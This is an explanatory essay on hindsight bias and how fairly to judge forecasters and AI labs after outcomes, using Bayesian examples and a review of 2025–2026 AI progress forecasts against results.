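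After an AI surprise, someone who says "nobody saw this coming" may still misremember a 5% forecast as 20%. Another forecaster may quote an old number correctly but wrongly believe the event was inevitable.

What people say may also depend on whether anyone could blame them. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had some control over a bad outcome tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame. Bystanders to an election or a match tend to say they knew it would happen, which makes them look knowledgeable. An early study of a factory layoff, which Groß and Bayen describe, loosely fits this idea. Workers who lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias than those who kept them and than other people in the community. If an AI model caused an accident, its developers might similarly call the accident unforeseeable while outside commentators called it obvious,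 and neither reaction would show what anyone had expected.

### Does a big surprise reverse the bias?

Fischhoff found that learning how an event ended raised people's estimates of that ending's odds by a larger factor when the ending was less likely, which suggests that a big surprise should produce a strong bias. But astonished people seem well placed to remember that they expected something else. In *I could never have expected it to happen* (1990), David Mazursky and Chezy Ofir reported three experiments in which, after an unexpected event, people's recalled judgments moved away from what had happened, the opposite of hindsight bias.

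Mark and Mellor (1994), in *we don't expect it happened*, disputed that these experiments showed a reversal of hindsight bias. Participants had rated a product's quality, whereas participants in hindsight bias studies judge how likely an event was. Suppose someone expects a new phone to deserve 6 out of 10, finds that it deserves 9, and then recalls having expected a 4. The person may have forgotten the 6, or may now give the same expectation a lower number because a phone of that quality looks worse beside the new one. Mark and Mellor called the second possibility a contrast effect. They added that people may mark down similar products because they want one to stand out.

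Mazursky and Ofir replied in *I knew it all along under all conditions?* (1996) that these alternatives did not explain their results. They accepted that hindsight bias is robust and asked only that theories allow for the reversal. Ofir and Mazursky then reported three more experiments in *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?* (1997), in which low or moderate surprise produced the usual bias and high surprise reversed it. They argued that strong surprise makes people aware of how far the outcome is from what they knew before, so they can't absorb it without noticing.

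Mark and Mellor's objection to the use of quality ratings in the 1990 experiments still seems serious, because remembering how good one expected a product to be differs from remembering how likely one thought an event was. The objection does not rule out reversals elsewhere. For example, felt foreseeability fell in Groß and Bayen's study, which did not involve rating products.

Mark Pezzo's account in *Surprise, Defense, or Making Sense* (2003) can explain both patterns. It distinguishes the surprise people first feel when an event violates their expectations from the surprise that remains after they try to explain it. The initial surprise makes them look for an explanation. If they find one, little surprise remains and hindsight bias is usually stronger. If they don't, the bias shrinks or reverses. An expected event produces little bias because people hardly try to explain it. Pezzo's four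 experiments supported this account.

It also helps explain Fischhoff's results. His passage about the Gurkhas contained reasons for almost any ending, so students who read an unlikely ending could easily explain it. Roese and Vohs reach a similar conclusion from later research, in which surprising outcomes increased hindsight bias only when people could explain them. They also describe experiments in which people gave either two or ten explanations for what had happened. Those who gave ten found the task harder and showed less hindsight bias.

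Pezzo's account is probably the best of these, but a supporter can fit it to either result after the fact, by saying that people who show the bias must have found an explanation and people who don't must have failed to find one. A fair test has to measure or control the explanations separately. The account may also be incomplete. *The role of surprise in hindsight bias* (Müller and Stahlberg, 2007) proposes that people also use the feeling of surprise directly as a clue to how wrong they were ("I was amazed, so I must have given it a low number"). On that view, someone who remembers being amazed might recall a low forecast even after finding a good explanation.

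### The days and months after a model release

None of these psychologists wrote about AI models, but their views lead to different predictions. Suppose a forecaster says in January that there is a 10% chance that an AI model will pass a very hard test by the end of the year. In June, a lab releases a model that passes it. A week later, and again after six months, an interviewer asks her what probability she gave in January.

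| View | One week after the release | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Fischhoff: people absorb an outcome at once without noticing | She recalls more than 10%. | She recalls a still higher number as her memory of the original fades. |
| Mazursky and Ofir: strong surprise reverses the bias | If the result astonished her, she recalls 10% or less. | She still recalls a low number if she remembers her astonishment. |
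| Mark and Mellor: the 1990 experiments showed no reversal | She recalls more than 10%, but may say she had expected less of the model's quality than she really had. | She gives much the same answers. |
| Pezzo: the result depends on finding an explanation | She recalls 10% or less if the result still puzzles her, and more than 10% if she can explain it. | She recalls more than 10% if she has found an explanation by then. |

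The clearest difference is between Pezzo's view and that of Mazursky and Ofir. If Pezzo is right, a person could say "nobody could have known" in June and "it was obvious" in December, because by then she had read a convincing account of how the lab got the result. Mazursky and Ofir's view gives no particular reason to expect this change unless she also forgets how surprised she was. An interviewer could test this by asking about two equally unexpected results, one that people soon learned to explain and one that remained unexplained. Pezzo's account predicts that hindsight bias will grow mainly for the first.

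The change can happen quickly. AI companies often publish an explanation with a new model, and commentators add their own within hours. Someone who already believes that more computing power leads to better models has an explanation ready before the release. This may be why a reader of Scott Aaronson's blog called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "very predictable" within minutes, though the reader may actually have predicted it.

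An explanation doesn't have to be true to increase the bias. Fischhoff's students found reasons for endings he had made up. People may also show the bias without knowing the outcome. *I knew it all along*, von der Beck's 2018 dissertation, reports two studies in which a plausible guess about what had happened produced about as much bias as definite knowledge. Rumours about an unreleased model could therefore change people's memories before anyone outside the lab has used it.

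### Written accounts

People who want to know how foreseeable an event was often read accounts by writers who knew how it ended. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022), in *What determines hindsight bias in written work?*, examined 40 Wikipedia articles about various events and found hindsight bias in them. They then ran three experiments, each varying one condition, in which 720 people wrote or edited articles. The amount of bias depended on how strongly the event made people want an explanation and on whether they had verifiable information about its causes. Pezzo's account also predicts more bias under these conditions.

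Giving the writers content policies made no detectable difference. Wikipedia requires its authors to take a neutral point of view and use verifiable sources, but von der Beck explains how an article can follow both rules and still show hindsight bias. A writer who knows the outcome looks for facts that led to it. The article may then contain only true, properly sourced facts but leave out equally good evidence that pointed to a different outcome. Having several authors may not help, since they all know the outcome.

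Hindsight bias can also spread through writing. Von der Beck found that people with more hindsight bias wrote more biased articles, and that reading a biased article could increase the reader's own bias. An event may therefore seem more foreseeable as people read more about it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, the public quickly learned about the earthquake and tsunami, but learned only later that the staff had been unprepared. The later information was useful for preventing another accident, but it also gave readers another reason to think this one had been obvious.

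Meuer and colleagues suspect that accounts of disasters, research reports and written expert opinions may be especially prone to hindsight bias. A report on an AI accident could be all three. Readers can open the version of a Wikipedia article from the week before an event and see what its editors thought worth mentioning then. But an investigator's report on an AI accident usually has no version from before the accident, so readers would need the lab's documents from that time, including the ones the investigator left out.

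## When is it reasonable to judge reasoning by its results?

A result is fair evidence about someone's reasoning when it helps the judge infer something they don't know, such as what a lab's tests had found or whether a forecaster's method works. Most real judgments about AI fit this description, because outsiders seldom have all the relevant information. But the evidence is usually weaker than people think, and they weaken it further when they look only at the predictions that came true.

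### When the decision maker knew more than the judge

Baron and Hershey accept that a result can stand in for facts the judge lacks. They think this is especially justified when decision makers have a motive to deceive people about what they knew.

In *Finding Error*, the law professor Chris Sanchirico (2003) says it is rational to use an outcome to judge what someone else knew if that person may have been in a position to know the risk and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. One of the works he cites discusses police searches. Officers may act on small signs that they can't fully describe in court, so finding contraband makes it more likely that the signs were really there.

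AI labs often meet both conditions. They run tests that nobody else sees, and after an accident they have legal and commercial reasons to keep the results private. Some labs may also have good reasons for secrecy, for example if a test report explains how to misuse the model, but outsiders still don't know what the tests found.

Suppose outsiders can't see the file of the invented lab, whose release was worthwhile only if the chance of a serious cyberattack was below 20%. They think there is a 20% chance that the lab's tests were alarming, which would put the risk of an attack at 30%, and an 80% chance that the tests were reassuring, which would put it at 5%. Out of 100 such releases, they would expect 20 × 0.30 = 6 attacks after alarming tests and 80 × 0.05 = 4 after reassuring ones. If an attack then happens, they should raise their estimate of the chance that the lab ignored alarming results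 from 20% to 60%.

That is a serious suspicion, though four of the ten attacks would still follow a sound decision. Reassuring test results in the lab's complete files would remove the suspicion, but a few documents the lab picked should count for less.

If the lab refuses to open its files, the refusal may be evidence too. Suppose 90% of labs with alarming results would refuse, and 50% of labs with reassuring results would. The suspicion that this lab's results were alarming then rises from 60% to about 73%. But if every lab would refuse because its lawyers insist on it, the refusal should not change the suspicion.

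Hidden knowledge also makes some experiments on hindsight bias harder to interpret. Sanchirico describes one by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski about a city that had to decide whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge for debris in winter. The watchman was worth paying if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Fewer than a quarter of the people who considered the decision in advance thought he was worth paying. More than half of those who played jurors after a flood held the city responsible.

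Both groups read the same background material, but a juror might reasonably suspect that a city knows more about its river than a short summary contains. Sanchirico argues that experiments that don't rule out this inference may overstate the bias.

Psychologists have also argued about this. Hershey and Baron (1992) wrote that an outcome can be a valid but imperfect sign of a decision's quality whenever the decision maker has, or should have, more information than the judge. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism of earlier research rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of reasoning that because rain makes streets wet and this street is wet, it has rained.

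The objection is right that a wet street doesn't prove it rained, but it does make rain more likely. How much more likely depends on how often streets get wet for other reasons. In the lab example, those other reasons correspond to the four attacks that followed reassuring tests, which an angry observer can easily forget.

Baron and Hershey also accept that people can use a result to revise the odds for later decisions of the same kind, as with the deck in their card experiment whose mix of red and black cards was unknown. If every mix is equally likely and the first card drawn is red, the chance of red on the next draw, after the card is put back, rises from a half to about two-thirds. The first release of a new kind of AI model is more like a draw from this deck than from an ordinary one. An accident should make every lab more careful about the next release, even if the first lab had no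 good reason to hold back.

### Dorst's defence of hindsight

Sanchirico thinks the inference is reasonable only when people judge others. He calls it irrational for people to let an outcome affect their view of what they would have thought without knowing it. Kevin Dorst (2024), in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, argues that this can be rational.

Dorst begins with an example about estimating someone else's opinion. A reader who has no idea whether Dorst likes broccoli might guess that his brother thinks it 60% likely that he does. Dorst then reveals that he does like it. Since his brother may well have known, the reader should raise the estimate of his brother's confidence, perhaps to 80% or 90%.

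Dorst then applies the same reasoning to a person's own past opinion. Someone asked whether Joe Biden is too old to campaign effectively may answer "75%" without being sure this is exactly what they think. If they trust their own judgment, learning that he is too old gives them reason to think they had been leaning that way.

The argument assumes that people are not certain what probability they originally gave an event. It also assumes that they expect this probability to be correlated with the truth, so that it tends to be higher for things that turn out to be true. Dorst proves that anyone who meets this second condition and updates by the rules of probability must raise their estimate of their original probability when they learn that the event happened.

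A stronger form of trust also gives the size of the increase. Call the unknown earlier probability p, and suppose that events given a probability of p happen a fraction p of the time. Before the event, the best estimate of p is its average, E[p], with each possible value weighted by how likely it is. After the event happens, it is E[p²]/E[p], where E[p²] is the average of p² with the same weights.

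Suppose a researcher can't remember whether the probability p she gave a breakthrough in January was 0.2 or 0.6, and finds both equally plausible. Her estimate of p is 0.4. In 100 such cases, she would have said 0.2 in 50, and the breakthrough would follow in 10 of them. She would have said 0.6 in the other 50, and it would follow in 30. So if the breakthrough happens, the chance that she said 0.6 is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Her new estimate of p is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The formula gives the same answer, because E[p²] = (0.04 + 0.36)/2 = 0.2, and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

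If the breakthrough doesn't happen, her estimate should fall to about 0.33. She gives a breakthrough a 40% chance, and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.33 is 0.4 again, so the increases and decreases cancel out on average. People's memories don't seem to balance in this way. In Fischhoff and Beyth's study of Nixon's trips, students tended to raise their recalled probabilities for events they believed had happened, but did not clearly lower them for events they believed had not. Dorst's argument can justify the increases, but it requires the decreases as well.

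The size of the shift depends on how unsure people are. If the researcher knew she had said either 0.39 or 0.41, the breakthrough should hardly change her estimate. In Fischhoff's Gurkha experiment, learning that Britain had won raised the average estimate for a British victory from 33.8% to 57.2%. By the formula above, a shift that large makes sense if a typical student found 6% and 62% equally plausible as the right reading of the passage. That is a lot of doubt, but perhaps not unreasonable for people who have read 150 words about an obscure war.

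The assumption of trust can also fail. If a forecaster's past probabilities for AI breakthroughs had nothing to do with which ones happened, she has no reason to think this breakthrough reveals what she believed. Dorst says his argument doesn't show that any particular case of hindsight bias is rational, or that people shift by the right amount. They may trust their earlier opinions too much.

### What a written forecast changes

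If the researcher finds a note from January that records p as 0.2, she is no longer uncertain about p, and the formula leaves her estimate at 0.2 whatever happens. Dorst agrees that the shift is not justified when someone is certain of their earlier judgment.

A reader commented on *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* that someone who forecasts an election in 2022 and is later asked what the forecast was should repeat the original numbers. Adjusting them towards the result would make the forecaster look better than they were. Dorst replied that people don't always state their own opinions accurately, so the forecaster's true opinion may have differed from the number they gave. Another reader answered that learning the answers after an exam doesn't entitle anyone to say they "really" knew them during it.

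The critics have the better argument about forecasting records. Dorst may be right that a person can write 0.2 and privately lean towards 0.6, but other people had only the 0.2 to plan with.

His argument applies much better to vague predictions, which are common in debates about AI. Suppose someone wrote that a breakthrough this year was "a real possibility", and a reader thinks this is equally likely to mean a probability of 0.2 or 0.6. The reader's estimate of what the writer meant is then 0.4. If the breakthrough happens, the reader can reasonably raise that estimate to 0.5, but has no reason to revise the number of a rival who honestly wrote down 0.4. So even a perfectly rational reader will give the vague writer more credit than the rival. The reader would also have to mark the vague writer down if the breakthrough didn't happen, but people are less likely to dig up an old remark about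 something that never happened.

A written forecast shows what someone believed, but not whether the evidence supported that belief. Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that outcomes can help to answer that question too, even for a judge who has all the evidence. He imagines someone who analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two formulas is correct. One puts an exposed person's chance of cancer at 0.999, and the other puts it at 0.001. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first formula is almost certainly correct, so the analyst has learned from the outcome how strongly the original data supported a prediction of cancer.

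People who forecast AI progress face a less extreme version of this problem. Two forecasters may look at the same test scores, and one expects the trend to continue while the other expects it to flatten. If the next model's score falls on the trend line, that is some evidence that extending the trend was the better way to read the scores. Hedden concludes that track records matter when people choose between methods.

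A critic who has read the invented lab's whole file can still say that the attack is evidence that the testers misread their results. If the testers' method implied a 10% risk and a rival method implied 30%, the attack triples the odds that the rival method, rather than the testers', is right. That is a good reason to examine the rival method before the next release, but the directors could be at fault only if they had reason to prefer it at the time. Baron and Hershey's students could not justify their lower ratings by saying that the probabilities had been misjudged, because the experimenters had given them the correct ones.

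Hedden also sets limits to his defence. People can shift further than the evidence warrants, or shift because they want to protect their self-esteem.

### How much is one correct prediction worth?

Suppose most forecasters give an AI breakthrough a 10% chance and one gives it 25%. An observer thinks there is a 20% chance that this one forecaster has real insight, in which case 25% is the right figure. Otherwise, 10% is right. Then the breakthrough happens.

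Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, compares the two ways this could have happened. The chance that she is insightful and the breakthrough happens is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The chance that she isn't and it happens anyway is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. So the probability that she is insightful rises from 20% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.08), or about 38%. The observer should trust her nearly twice as much as before, but should still think she probably isn't insightful. If the breakthrough hadn't happened, the probability would have fallen only slightly, to about 17%.

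The outcome would have been stronger evidence about her insight if her forecast had been bolder. If she had said 90%, a breakthrough would have raised the probability that she is insightful from 20% to about 69%, and no breakthrough would have lowered it to under 3%. This is one reason to be suspicious when someone who gave a modest probability gets the credit that someone who was nearly certain would deserve.

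A success is not evidence of good judgment when nobody could have predicted the outcome. In another version of Baron and Hershey's card experiment, the partner drew first from the ordinary deck and then from the mystery deck, with no way to predict either card. Of the 27 students who read that both draws won, five became more willing to let the partner make their next choices and none became less willing. Of the 26 who read that both draws lost, two became more willing and eight became less willing.

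### Choosing the winners afterwards

After a surprise, people usually look for someone who predicted it. Suppose 1,000 people make predictions about an event. Ten are skilled and each have a 50% chance of being right, while the other 990 are unskilled and each have a 5% chance. On average, 5 skilled people and 49.5 unskilled people will be right, so only about 9% of the successful predictors are skilled.

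One success is still strong evidence, since it raises the chance that a person is skilled from 1% to 9%. The chance remains low because so few people were skilled to begin with. A second and third success raise it much further if the forecasts are independent, but forecasts about AI often aren't.

| Correct predictions in a row | Skilled people remaining | Unskilled people remaining | Share who are skilled |
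|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 | 49.5 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.12 | 91% |

When enough people make predictions, some can have long winning streaks by luck. *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* discusses an octopus that became famous for picking winners at the football World Cup. The chance of calling eight coin flips correctly is one in 256. But thousands of pundits and millions of other people also made predictions about the tournament, so some were bound to finish with perfect records.

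Picking one success from a person's record can be even more misleading. Suppose each of the 1,000 people makes 20 independent predictions and then shows only one that came true. Nearly all the skilled people will have one to show, but so will about 64% of the unskilled. Seeing a single success raises the chance that someone is skilled from 1% to only about 1.6%. An old post that correctly predicted an AI breakthrough is hard to judge without seeing the author's other predictions.

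### When a successful prediction is a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can indicate poor judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who take all the available information into account seldom predict extreme events, because such events are rare. People who overreact to a single sign predict them more often, so they make more of the extreme predictions that come true.

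In an invented example, careful forecasters predict a crash in 1% of quarters and are right half the time, so they correctly predict a crash in 0.5% of quarters. Reckless forecasters predict one in 20% of quarters and are right a tenth of the time, so they are correct in 2% of quarters. If the two groups are equally large, four out of five correct crash predictions come from reckless forecasters.

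Being right still counts in a forecaster's favour here. Before anyone knows whether a predicted crash will come, the odds are 20 to 1 that the forecaster is reckless. If the crash comes, the odds fall to 4 to 1. Making such a prediction at all is evidence of recklessness, and one success isn't enough to outweigh it.

*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes newspaper data on three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. It reports that the forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those with one or two spectacular successes had better reputations, although they were wrong more often than right.

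Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of the economist Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited a visit to a California jeans manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

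Denrell says even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. That may be too strong for AI, because his conclusion depends on the consensus being fairly good, as it was for inflation and interest rates, and on bold forecasters being wrong most of the time. If the consensus is repeatedly wrong in the same direction, as recent forecasts of AI progress mostly have been, disagreeing with it is a much weaker sign of recklessness. To tell skill from luck, an observer would need to see how the bold forecasters did on questions where little happened.

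Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show what goes wrong when people leave those questions out. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster, who made the best use of the available information, with an "extremist", who always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But on roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the ideal forecaster missed by 1.35 and the extremist by 1.16. An outcome is usually that high partly because of luck nobody could foresee, so a good forecast falls short and an exaggerated one lands closer.

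If people check forecasts only after disasters, forecasters do well by always predicting disaster. The pressure to do so can be severe. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public, and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

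Lerch and colleagues point out that the problem goes away if people group cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For AI, that means collecting every event a forecaster gave a 10% chance and checking whether about a tenth of them happened. A list of breakthroughs and who predicted each one can't provide this check.

### A test for separating learning from bias

An observer who wants to change their opinion of a forecaster or a lab after a result can work through four steps.

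1. Name something about the reasoning that is still unknown and that the result could help to reveal. If there is nothing, the opinion shouldn't change.
2. Estimate how likely the result was if the suspicion is true, and how likely it was if the suspicion is false. Dividing the first number by the second gives the factor by which the odds should change.
3. Work out how far the opinion would have moved after the opposite result. Weighted by how likely each result was, the two movements should cancel out.
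4. Find out how the case came to attention. If somebody picked it because of its result, count the other people and predictions they could have picked.

Suppose a commentator first thought there was a 20% chance that the invented lab's tests were alarming, and is 95% sure of it after the attack. The odds have risen from 1 to 4 to 19 to 1, a factor of 76, which is justified only if an attack was 76 times as likely after alarming tests as after reassuring ones. If alarming tests meant a 30% risk of attack, reassuring tests must have meant a risk of about 0.4%. A commentator who before the release had put the risk after reassuring tests at 5% should now be only 60% sure that the tests were alarming.

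The third step catches a different mistake, which is failing to count a quiet period in the lab's favor. Six quiet months should have lowered the commentator's suspicion from 20% to about 16%, because a 10% chance of a 40-point rise must be balanced by a 90% chance of a fall of about 4.4 points. If the commentator would have ignored six quiet months, their suspicion of the lab could have risen but not fallen.

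The second step is the easiest to get wrong, because someone who already knows about the attack has to estimate how likely it was. Hindsight bias can distort both numbers, and a hostile commentator can choose numbers that justify the verdict. Writing them down on the day of the release is much safer. A commentator who recorded 30% and 5% has already committed to 60% if an attack comes, and would need new evidence to go higher.

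## How wrong were forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026, and who gained credit?

People who followed AI closely predicted most of 2025's benchmark scores fairly well, but they expected AI companies to earn only about half of what those companies earned. The errors then grew larger. Within months, AI reached scores that experts had forecast for 2030, and in September 2026 it solved the kind of mathematical problem that the typical AI researcher had expected it to solve around 2054. How much credit or blame anyone deserves depends on what they wrote down beforehand.

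### A survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared the 421 respondents' answers with what happened. Most respondents had found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

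| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
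| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, but that accuracy depended on people who answered late, who had a big advantage. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a reported score of 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast of people who had answered in the weeks before the announcement.

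The largest error was on Cybench, and the organisers caused some of it. They told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, to 62%. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when it put the result at 66.3%, but later raised the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

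These errors were not all in the same direction. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

The revenue forecasts were more clearly wrong. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue multiplied by 12) was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents had started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's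 most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

People who expected superhuman AI soon predicted faster progress on benchmarks in 2025 than people with longer timelines did, but they were no more accurate. The people with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is a weak test of whether either group understands the technology better, because even the "long" timelines were fairly short: 90% of respondents expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2040. Still, the 2025 results gave observers no good reason to start trusting one group over the other.

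On one question, respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would rate a model as a high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't be able to resolve the question. Epoch AI nevertheless reports the answer as "Yes", because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard. So the 30% either counts as an underestimate or can't be scored, depending on whether the old standard still applies, which the organisers had to decide after the rating system had changed.

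### What a panel of experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the participants for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in June 2025, whereas anyone could answer AI Digest's survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and others, describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make new forecasts every month. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part.

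| Question | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Experts, late 2025: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts, spring 2026: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |
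| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath | 23% of experts expected AI to have all but mastered it by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It is less dramatic than it looks because the score covers only 15 problems, according to a note below the article. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2030 equals about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. Four earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps higher because the benchmark's problems change over time. On either figure, AI reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

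The task lengths come from METR, which tests AI agents and measures each task by how long it takes a human expert. When LEAP opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Panellists had expected the record to roughly double by the end of the year, but it did so while some of them may still have been answering the survey.

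The two surveys suggest that forecasts depended more on who answered than on when they answered. By January 2025, AI Digest's respondents were forecasting a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of that year. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and says he was more bullish than most. The panel expected a lower score even though it had seen at least seven more months of progress.

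Panellists have since raised their expectations, but only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question from mid-2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. On the question's ten-level scale, 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert still gave 2050 as the year when most of the panel would agree that AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

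Such small changes could mean that panellists had learned too little from their errors, or that they think benchmark scores are a poor guide to AI's effect on society. Todd agrees that AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment. The survey also closed in May, before the results that surprised people most.

### Why mathematics was the biggest surprise

In December 2024 the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, and it summarised the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the median answer was that AI wouldn't solve an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem until about 2054. Researchers were less cautious about some other tasks. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers a year earlier, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents gave at least an even chance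 that AI would build a payment website from scratch by 2028.

The first sign that forecasts about mathematics might be wrong came in July 2025, when AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But contest problems have known answers, so the result didn't show that AI could do research. A year later, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, according to Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026). On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In October it released 372 more papers, which Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*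 (2026) calls full of "clever new ideas". The Riemann proof followed in November.

Luck affected the exact date of the Navier–Stokes solution. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026). The company had begun training a new model four days earlier and decided to try it on the problems still open. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and found that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth external force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Another model then spent 17 hours checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The attempt cost about $10 million. Nobody in 2024 could have known that a rumour would prompt OpenAI to make the attempt that week, so a forecaster who named 2026 deserves little more credit than one who named 2027.

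The 28-year gap between 2054 and 2026 is also weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because someone whose best single guess is 2054 can still see a 10% chance by 2027. LEAP asked experts for such probabilities, and the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. About one in ten events with a 10% chance should happen, so this miss alone wouldn't discredit the panel. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance by 2030 at 50% or more and another quarter putting it at 10% or less.

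Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls this forecast "woefully off". If he was answering LEAP's question, though, the forecast will probably score well, because that question depends on the Clay Institute's two-year rule. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that a solution must also appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so neither solution can qualify by the end of 2027.

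Dan Mayland had based his 2% on that rule. Todd says he went wrong because he didn't expect AI to master FrontierMath so quickly and thought that solving problems with known answers might be much easier than having new ideas. A scoring formula would reward both men for a low number, although only Mayland had a good reason for it.

### How much credit does Eric Schmidt deserve?

Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in maths. He says Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025 and that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called it "pure fantasy". An observer would need to know several other things before concluding that Schmidt understood AI and Marcus didn't.

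It is unclear exactly what Schmidt predicted, because Todd's sentence about him gives no wording, deadline or probability. A forecast that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2026 would have been extraordinary, but a remark that AI might match the best mathematicians within a few years would have been much less so. A quarter of LEAP's experts already gave AI at least a 50% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030.

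Schmidt's reasons matter too. If he argued that AI would improve fastest in subjects where a computer can check the answer, the results support his reasoning, and he deserves to be heard on what comes next. If he expected AI to improve rapidly at everything, maths was only one of many subjects where he might have been right. He was thinking about superintelligence that month, and Smith (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*, reports his warning that the United States was badly prepared for the technology's "natural limit", which he took to be electricity. That warning concerns AI in general and doesn't explain why maths would come first.

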